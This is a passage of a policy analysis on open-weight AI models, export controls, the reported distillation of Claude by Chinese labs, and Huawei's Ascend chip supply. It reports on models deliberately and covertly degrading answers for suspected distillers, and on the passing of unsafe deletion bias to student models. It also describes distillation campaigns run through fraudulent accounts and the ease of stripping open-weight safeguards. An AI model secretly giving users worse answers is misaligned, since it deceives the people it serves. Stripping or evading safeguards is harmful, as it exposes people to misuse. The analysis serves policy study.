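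In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report. The committees' chairmen write in the foreword that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that anyone can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

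At $2 an hour, $3,000 pays for 1,500 hours on an H100, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP at 40 per cent of full speed. That is a fifth of the smallest training run that developers would have to report under MIRI's draft treaty. Compute thresholds are too high to catch this kind of training, and lowering them enough to catch it would also cover many harmless small projects.

The chairmen argue for building an American alternative to Chinese models, which they compare to Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove that equipment from American networks. Their comparison with Mythos Preview comes from an American developer rather than their own tests, and Epoch AI's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. They also write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cybersecurity. AISI's estimate of a four to seven month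 lag partly supports this, but Epoch AI had put the lag at six to seven months only weeks earlier.

Their argument that models are hard to trace is stronger. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Inspectors can look for a telephone mast, but they have no comparable way to find every copy of a model.

### What still takes chips

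Users of published weights still need hardware to run them. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at about 4 bits per parameter, so they take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. All of them normally have to be in the chips' memory, although K3 uses only a small part for each token, because the next token may need a different part. A server with eight of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, at 288 gigabytes each, has 2.3 terabytes. It can hold K3 and has 0.9 terabytes left for the text that users are working on.

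Under MIRI's draft treaty, an owner could run K3 without registering any chips. The treaty exempts up to 16 H100s or their equivalent in computing speed, regardless of memory. Sixteen H100s don't have quite enough memory for K3, but six of the Blackwell chips do, with 1,728 gigabytes in total, and they count as only about 15 H100s.

Serving the public is another matter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. If K3 handled all of them, at two operations per active parameter, the computation would be

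2 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day

That daily total is nearly as much computing power as the lower estimate for training K3. Supplying it would take about 240,000 H100s, or 12,000 eight-chip Blackwell servers, running at 40 per cent of full speed. Fireworks needs fewer in practice because much of its traffic goes to smaller models. Still, a country with few chips could not offer K3 to most of its people.

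Moonshot has had trouble finding enough chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that the company looked for Nvidia chips in Europe, mainly for inference. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia after the American rule on remote access in November. Chip controls can still limit what Moonshot sells and trains next, but they can't take K3 back from anyone who has downloaded it.

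Chip controls also do little to stop a single attacker, such as a criminal group, which doesn't need 12,000 servers. One full run of AISI's simulated network attack, with 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

### Where the law can still reach

A government has much more power over a model that stays on its developer's servers than over one whose weights are published, as an American order of June 2026 shows. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

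The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company by notifying it. The Harvard Law Review's blog notes that it is unsettled whether a developer exports anything when it answers a prompt from someone abroad. BIS had said for years that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not an export, which makes it harder for the government to argue that answering a prompt is one. Commerce later reversed the order.

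Whatever its legal merits, the order worked because a single company ran the model on servers it could switch off. Five months later, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three new networks. A letter from Washington could not have stopped the release, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and was giving the model away.

American companies also publish weights. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, 175 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. American export law has traditionally not controlled published technology. *The open weight paradox* explains that technology counts as "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and that even the short-lived control on model weights from January 2025 exempted published models.

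Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are one. American hosting companies could be another, and Nvidia offers K3 on its own site. But an order to American hosts would mostly affect law-abiding customers. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The article itself argues that mandatory safety reviews make little sense without some way to keep dangerous open models out of use. Peng's objection doesn't rule out government action before publication, when the developer still has the only copy, but the government would need authority over the developer.

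### What users gain

The features that make an open model hard to control are often the ones its users want. Users can run the model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job, and pay only for computing. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

Users also don't have to worry that a provider will change or withdraw the model. This may have seemed a minor advantage until June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 because of an American order addressed to someone else. The order gave foreign users a reason to prefer models that the American government can't take away from them. According to Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open weights to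 its customers abroad.

Both attackers and defenders can use open models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. They disagree partly about who has the staff to use such tools, because Hugging Face has AI engineers and most hospitals don't.

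### What a few months are worth

Since copies can't be recalled, controls can at most delay a capability that somebody will eventually publish. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why delay might be useful in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As training gets cheaper, more developers can reach any given level of capability, but the developers with the most compute also benefit from the lower costs and move further ahead. They therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives them and governments time to prepare before others catch up.

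Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this time an *adaptation buffer*. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments can't permanently stop a capability from spreading and should use the buffer to strengthen society's defences.

Open weights make the buffer much shorter. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 27 months to reach the leader's current level. With published weights, the wait falls to the capability lag of two to seven months, even for a group that could never have trained the model.

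How much a defender can do in that time depends on access to the closed models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations at first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is decent evidence that a head start can help. But finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and a published fix can show attackers where to look. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public in the browser's source code but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned them into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

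Some organisations are vulnerable to attackers using models well behind the frontier. The House report cites public accounts of breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Another few months of delay would help such organisations only if they used the time to improve their basic security.

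A more sceptical argument, published in Just Security, is that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI when open models spread new methods everywhere. This is a good objection to a policy of permanent American dominance, but a weaker one if the aim is delay, which requires only a few months' lead and a way to use those months.

The length of the buffer also depends on whether Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights. The House report describes new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would lengthen the lag for everyone outside China, while companies and agencies inside China could keep using the models.

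## Training on another model's answers: the reported distillation of Claude

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, customers can use the model's answers to train another model, a method called distillation. Anthropic has never published Claude's weights and does not sell access to Claude in China, but in February 2026 it reported that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models this way.

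### How a student learns from a teacher

In the oldest form of distillation, a *student* model learns to match the probabilities that a *teacher* model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training reduces

−Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens, at each position in the text. Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2. A student that matches these numbers learns the right answer and also learns that Sydney is a better guess than Melbourne. The finished sentence would have shown it only the word "Canberra".

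Distillation of language models is usually simpler. A developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them and trains the student on the answers (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*). Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn how to break a problem into steps.

The teacher can also help without writing the answers. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, the teacher grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The teacher can write new tasks for the student as well.

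An outside customer can't do all of this with a closed model. Many providers used to return token probabilities but have restricted them, and OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. Grading an answer, on the other hand, is an ordinary request. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model has no such limits:

| What the student learns from | Closed model | Published weights |
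|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all tokens | Mostly unavailable | Available |
| The teacher's reasoning | Usually a summary | Available in full |
| Written answers | Available | Available |
| Grades and new tasks | Available | Available |

### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and reports that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes almost four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 1 per cent to DeepSeek.

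| Company | Exchanges | Skills it sought | Evidence specific to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Timing matched the company's public product plans |

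Anthropic also relied on internet addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same customers. It caught the MiniMax campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic says leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It accuses the companies that reportedly distilled Claude of breaking its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

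The attributions are specific, but they rest on Anthropic's own logs, which its post describes but does not publish. Anthropic competes with all three companies and campaigns for export controls. It argues in the post that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls fail, when much of that progress depends on American models. This may be true, but it also serves Anthropic's interests.

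Anthropic published larger figures in September. Its new report named seven companies, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

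### A training run of less than a day

Anthropic's February post does not give the length of the exchanges. If each had 10,000 tokens, the total would be

(1.6 × 10^7) × 10^4 = 1.6 × 10^11 tokens

and one training pass over them, for a student with 32 billion active parameters like Kimi K2, would take

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 0.3 per cent of the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The table uses the same assumptions for each campaign and also shows how long 1,000 H100s would take at 40 per cent of full speed.

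| Campaign | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 × 10^9 | 2.9 × 10^20 | 12 minutes |
| Moonshot | 3.4 × 10^10 | 6.5 × 10^21 | 4.5 hours |
| MiniMax | 1.3 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 17 hours |
| Alibaba (May to July) | 1.5 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 8 days |

The real exchanges may have been much shorter. American security agencies later wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests closer to 1,000 tokens each. At that length, all the figures would be a tenth as large.

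Compute monitoring would almost certainly miss a run of this size. A run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP would use about 0.1 per cent of what a site with 10,000 H100s can do in 90 days, which is less than the normal variation in a training run's speed. The training data would fit on a single disk. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a developer would have to report a run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP, but not one a tenth of that size. An inspector who read the training data might suspect that another model had written it, but only the company that sold the answers is well placed to see them being collected.

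The legal rules for counting computation don't help much either. The AI Act's total includes computation used to generate synthetic data, but a customer could only guess how much Claude used to produce its answers.

The developer still needs a base model. Kimi K2's main training run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times as much as the pass over all 16 million exchanges. Chip controls can limit that stage, unless the developer starts from a model whose weights somebody else has published. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips, and so strengthens the case for controlling them. That requirement hardly applies to training on written answers, for which 1,000 H100s would be enough. The argument is more plausible for reinforcement learning with Claude as the grader, because the developer has to generate all the student model's attempts on its own chips.

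### What passes from teacher to student

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested commercial models as teachers for Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. It evaluated the student model on school math word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition math problems (MATH).

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
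| Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Compared with training on plain question-and-answer pairs, training on the teachers' reasoning raised the score by about 50 points on the easy problems but by only 1 to 5 points on the hard ones. Part of the large gain may come from learning to write out the working. A model this small may also be unable to follow harder reasoning, so the result does not show how much a student the size of Kimi K2 would gain.

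Summaries of the reasoning also helped the student, though less than the full text. Anthropic found the same in a more demanding test, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent, so hiding the full reasoning lowered the score by 8.6 points. The article does not include the student's score before distillation, so the total gain from Claude is unknown.

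Withholding token probabilities may matter even less to a large developer. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how much student models gained from matching their teacher's probabilities. On olympiad mathematics, a student with 0.6 billion parameters gained 4.3 points, one with 1.7 billion gained 2.6, one with 4 billion gained nothing and one with 8 billion lost a point. The students still had room to improve, as the one with 4 billion parameters had started at only 48 per cent. However, all of them were far smaller than the leading Chinese models.

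How the student uses the teacher also matters. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that could consult a closed teacher during long tasks, and was then trained on scores of its own attempts, reached 59.8 points. A student that imitated the responses it got from consulting the teacher reached 55.4, and one that consulted the teacher but skipped the distillation step reached 47.5. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to what a developer learned from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, some of which used Claude as a grader, may have taught it more per exchange than MiniMax's 13 million taught MiniMax.

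Student models can also pick up behaviours that nobody meant to teach them. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a bias towards deletion. When teacher and student both had 8 billion parameters, the student chose deletion 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent at baseline, though the result varied from 9 to 60 per cent across three training runs. Students with 32 billion parameters chose deletion 22.8 per cent of the time, compared with 6.6 per cent at baseline.

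Safeguards are less likely to pass to the student model. The student might learn to refuse some requests if the developer leaves Claude's refusals in the training data. But training on Claude's answers would not copy the classifiers that screen requests to Claude, because they are separate programs on Anthropic's servers.

### Whether Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5

The day before Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). This is technically possible, because a provider can hide a statistical pattern in its model's text, and a model trained on that text may reproduce the pattern. A published test for such a pattern would be much better evidence than an official's statement.

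Several AI researchers rejected Kratsios's accusation within a day, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). They pointed out that officials had shown no evidence, and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

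Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically to the officials that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July.

Two weeks is enough time for distillation at the end of training, though Xian is right that Moonshot could not have done K3's main training run on Fable's answers in that time. At Alibaba's alleged peak of almost 3 million exchanges a day, collecting 16 million would take under a week. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so a training pass over 1.6 × 10^11 tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP, or three days on 1,000 H100s.

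Xian's starting date of 1 July is also doubtful. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was already discussing Fable 5's safeguards on 10 June. Anthropic switched the model off two days later because of the American export order, so 1 July is presumably when access resumed. Moonshot therefore had at least a couple more days, in June, but this does not show that it used them.

The American government formally made the claim on 8 September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) states that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3 and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2. The agencies name six companies and think the Chinese government was likely aware of what the companies were doing.

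Parts of the three agencies' joint advisory look careless, though it carries more weight than a post on X. It says that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out in February, July and August 2025, after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use.

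Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, says that one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This makes it more credible that someone was collecting Fable's answers, but not that those answers explain K3's ability. China's foreign ministry called the American accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

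### How much of the gap distillation closes

The advisory calls distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' AI development, not merely a supplement to it. It bases this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Their scale shows that the companies thought the data were worth collecting, but not how much the data improved their models. After Anthropic's first disclosure in February, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* had called the size of that benefit the core question.

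AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Some of the examples are quite small:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.
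- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers at the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, to train a smaller model to organise such work.

The researchers published all this openly, so it is good evidence that the practice is common, but it is weak evidence about models like K3. The number of exchanges Anthropic reported in February is about 1,500 times the number of examples in the Shanghai data set. The researchers behind that data set also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Beijing encourages the technique as a way to get cheaper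 AI into factories, but the government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

Reuters' sources disagree about how important distillation is, and both sides have an interest in the answer they give. An American official said the US government believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

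Fedasiuk wants Washington to punish the companies, but he agrees more with the two industry sources. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he believes Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents is its own. He thinks ending these campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

The best test would be to train the same large base model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, but only the Chinese companies could do that with their own models. A rougher test, already under way, is whether Chinese models start to fall behind, as they should if distillation is the main reason for the narrow gap and Anthropic's new safeguards work as well as it says. They had not fallen behind by November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed frontier by 64 days on Raschka's measure, compared with 95 for K3. But Moonshot could have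 collected its data before the safeguards took effect, or from another company's model, so it is too early to conclude much.

### Countermeasures and their cost to honest customers

Anthropic took its first measures in February. It tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent customers had used most, so honest students, researchers and small companies now have to prove more about themselves. It also built software to recognise coordinated activity and began to share technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing helps because a campaign spread over several providers can look harmless to each of them, but it can also spread mistaken suspicions about customers.

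In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 per cent. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure counts the reasoning tokens they extract. It excludes any extraction that Anthropic did not detect, and it gives little information about ordinary answers and summaries, from which a student model can still learn a good deal.

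许 describes the measures and their costs in more detail:

- New developer accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation with Anthropic's latest models, so some developers have to update their software.
- Classifiers block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says they wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that these safeguards block.
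- Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

Even a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1 per cent can block many honest requests, because most requests are innocent. If one request in 10,000 were a real attempt, a million requests would contain 100 attempts, and the classifiers could also block up to 1,000 honest requests. Those customers would get no answer and still pay. Anthropic has also given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of business from distillers. It points out that losing this business gives other providers a reason to do nothing, and that distillers can move to whichever model has the weakest protection.

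A provider can also make its answers less useful for training. Libon and colleagues studied one method, which changes the teacher's choice of words in ways that harm a student. In its favourable range, it cuts the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent, but it also cuts the teacher's own accuracy by about 20 per cent, so every customer gets worse answers. The result also depended on how capable an opponent the test assumed, and Libon and colleagues warn that a defence tested only against a weak opponent can give companies and regulators a false sense of security.

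The security agencies' advisory recommends changing answers only for suspected distillers, which would spare most customers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that providers would do this without telling the user. A researcher wrongly suspected of distillation would then get subtly bad answers and have no way of knowing.

Anthropic had already run into this problem with Fable 5. As Willison reported in June, the model had hidden safeguards that made it less effective for customers developing rival models. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected that they could corrupt evaluations and legitimate work, and Anthropic apologised, according to AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026). The company said it would instead send such requests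 to a weaker model, and do so visibly. The security agencies made their recommendation three months later.

Governments can also respond to distillation with diplomacy and sanctions. Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. Bessent threatened sanctions the same month.

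Fedasiuk would impose sanctions for large-scale fraud, such as the use of false accounts, and not for distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. It would also protect two or three leading companies while harming every other developer. This distinction is sensible, but the government would have to prove who ran the accounts, and competitors of the accused hold most of the evidence in their logs. Sanctions on Moonshot could also affect American businesses that run its published models and had nothing to do with the fraud.

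## Controlling chip manufacture: Huawei's Ascend chips

A company that has downloaded or distilled a model still needs chips to run it, and few companies can make good ones. Governments could therefore control chip factories, and the machines and memory they depend on, instead of tracking finished chips around the world. Huawei is a good test of this approach, because American rules have cut it off from the leading supplier at most stages of making its Ascend chips.

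### From a wafer to an AI chip

An AI chip starts on a *wafer*, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines add thin layers of material to the wafer, print a pattern on each layer with light and etch the pattern in. After the last layer, the plant cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called *dies*.

The printing step is called *lithography*, and shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres. A plant with only DUV machines can still print small transistors by exposing a layer several times with shifted patterns. This *multipatterning* is slow and expensive, and each extra exposure can introduce errors.

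The logic die does the arithmetic and needs a constant supply of data from *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), a stack of memory dies. *Packaging* joins the logic dies and the memory on a base with thousands of fine connections.

Epoch AI, in a study of Huawei's plans up to 2030, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describe who leads each step and how far China has got:

| Step | Leading companies | China's position | Main foreign controls |
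|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Own advanced machines unlikely before 2030 | The Dutch government has licensed none for China |
| Other chipmaking tools | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Near the frontier in etching and deposition | United States since 2022, Japan and the Netherlands since 2023 |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | SMIC, several years behind | American ban on making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020 |
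| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT and XMC are starting production | United States since December 2024 |
| Packaging | TSMC | Strong, with decades of experience | Some tools, but hardly any for bonding dies |

### Equipment rules and the MATCH Act

More new controls on chipmaking equipment have been proposed than adopted in 2026. ChinaTalk found that Washington had not substantively updated its equipment controls since December 2024, and BIS's changes of January and November 2026 concern finished chips and their users. Unlike the United States, the Netherlands and Japan still let their toolmakers service machines in advanced Chinese plants, including types of machine that those companies may no longer sell there.

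The MATCH Act would close that gap. Members of Congress introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. It would ban sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China and restrict five Chinese companies by name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The five are SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains that the bill names companies as well as plants because a company can buy equipment for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one.

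The *MATCH Act* (2026), a committee draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, would direct American agencies to press allies to refuse licences for exports to the listed plants and for servicing there. Allies would have 150 days to comply. After that the United States would impose the restrictions itself through the *foreign direct product rule*, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

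Supporters tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, but IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Act may be delayed until 2027.

The allies object to the Act. It would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) reports that China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales, and that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to negotiate export controls instead of imposing them on each other. In November, Dutch members of parliament urged their government to resist the Act, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

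### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch calculated this from the memory available for each type of chip. The last column below converts the chips to H100 equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.76 H100s and either version of the newer 950 as about 0.5.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
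|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent across the range of the estimates.

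The 950 is about half as fast as an H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 on the 4-bit numbers that developers increasingly use for inference, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times next year. But a 950DT probably costs half as much as a B300 and has half the memory bandwidth, so the two may offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is writing its answer.

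The estimate for smuggled memory is the weakest part of this count. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and assumed the excess came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. But the estimate affects only a modest share of the 1.5 million chips, and the Wall Street Journal reported the same total based on Huawei's expectations. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has admitted supply can't keep up with demand.

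### Why memory is scarcer than logic dies

Tiny flaws ruin some of the dies on every wafer, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If the flaws are spread evenly, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of a die and D is the average number of flaws per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 per cent. With the same density of flaws, a die of about 665 square millimetres, as in the 910C, would have a yield of 18 per cent. For the 950's dies of about 400 square millimetres it would be 35 per cent. Huawei probably chose the smaller dies for this reason, even though they made the new chip slower on paper than the old one.

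SMIC's yields are uncertain. 3DTested, reporting an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says they are below TSMC's, but calculates that half of SMIC's advanced capacity would give Huawei over 5 million dies even at a yield under 50 per cent.

A rough calculation also suggests that logic dies are not the limit. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, and at 35 per cent about 49 of them work. Each 950 contains two. The 1.07 million 950s in the table then take

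1,070,000 × 2 ÷ 49 ≈ 44,000 wafers

SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Making all of the year's Ascend 950s would therefore take less than one month of that capacity, or about a month and a half if the yield were half as high.

HBM is much harder for Huawei to get. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before the American controls took effect. A 910C uses eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. CXMT is projected to expand from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Even so, with Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

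Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost 3 times to 9. By then the speed of each chip will matter more. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

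### The dies from TSMC

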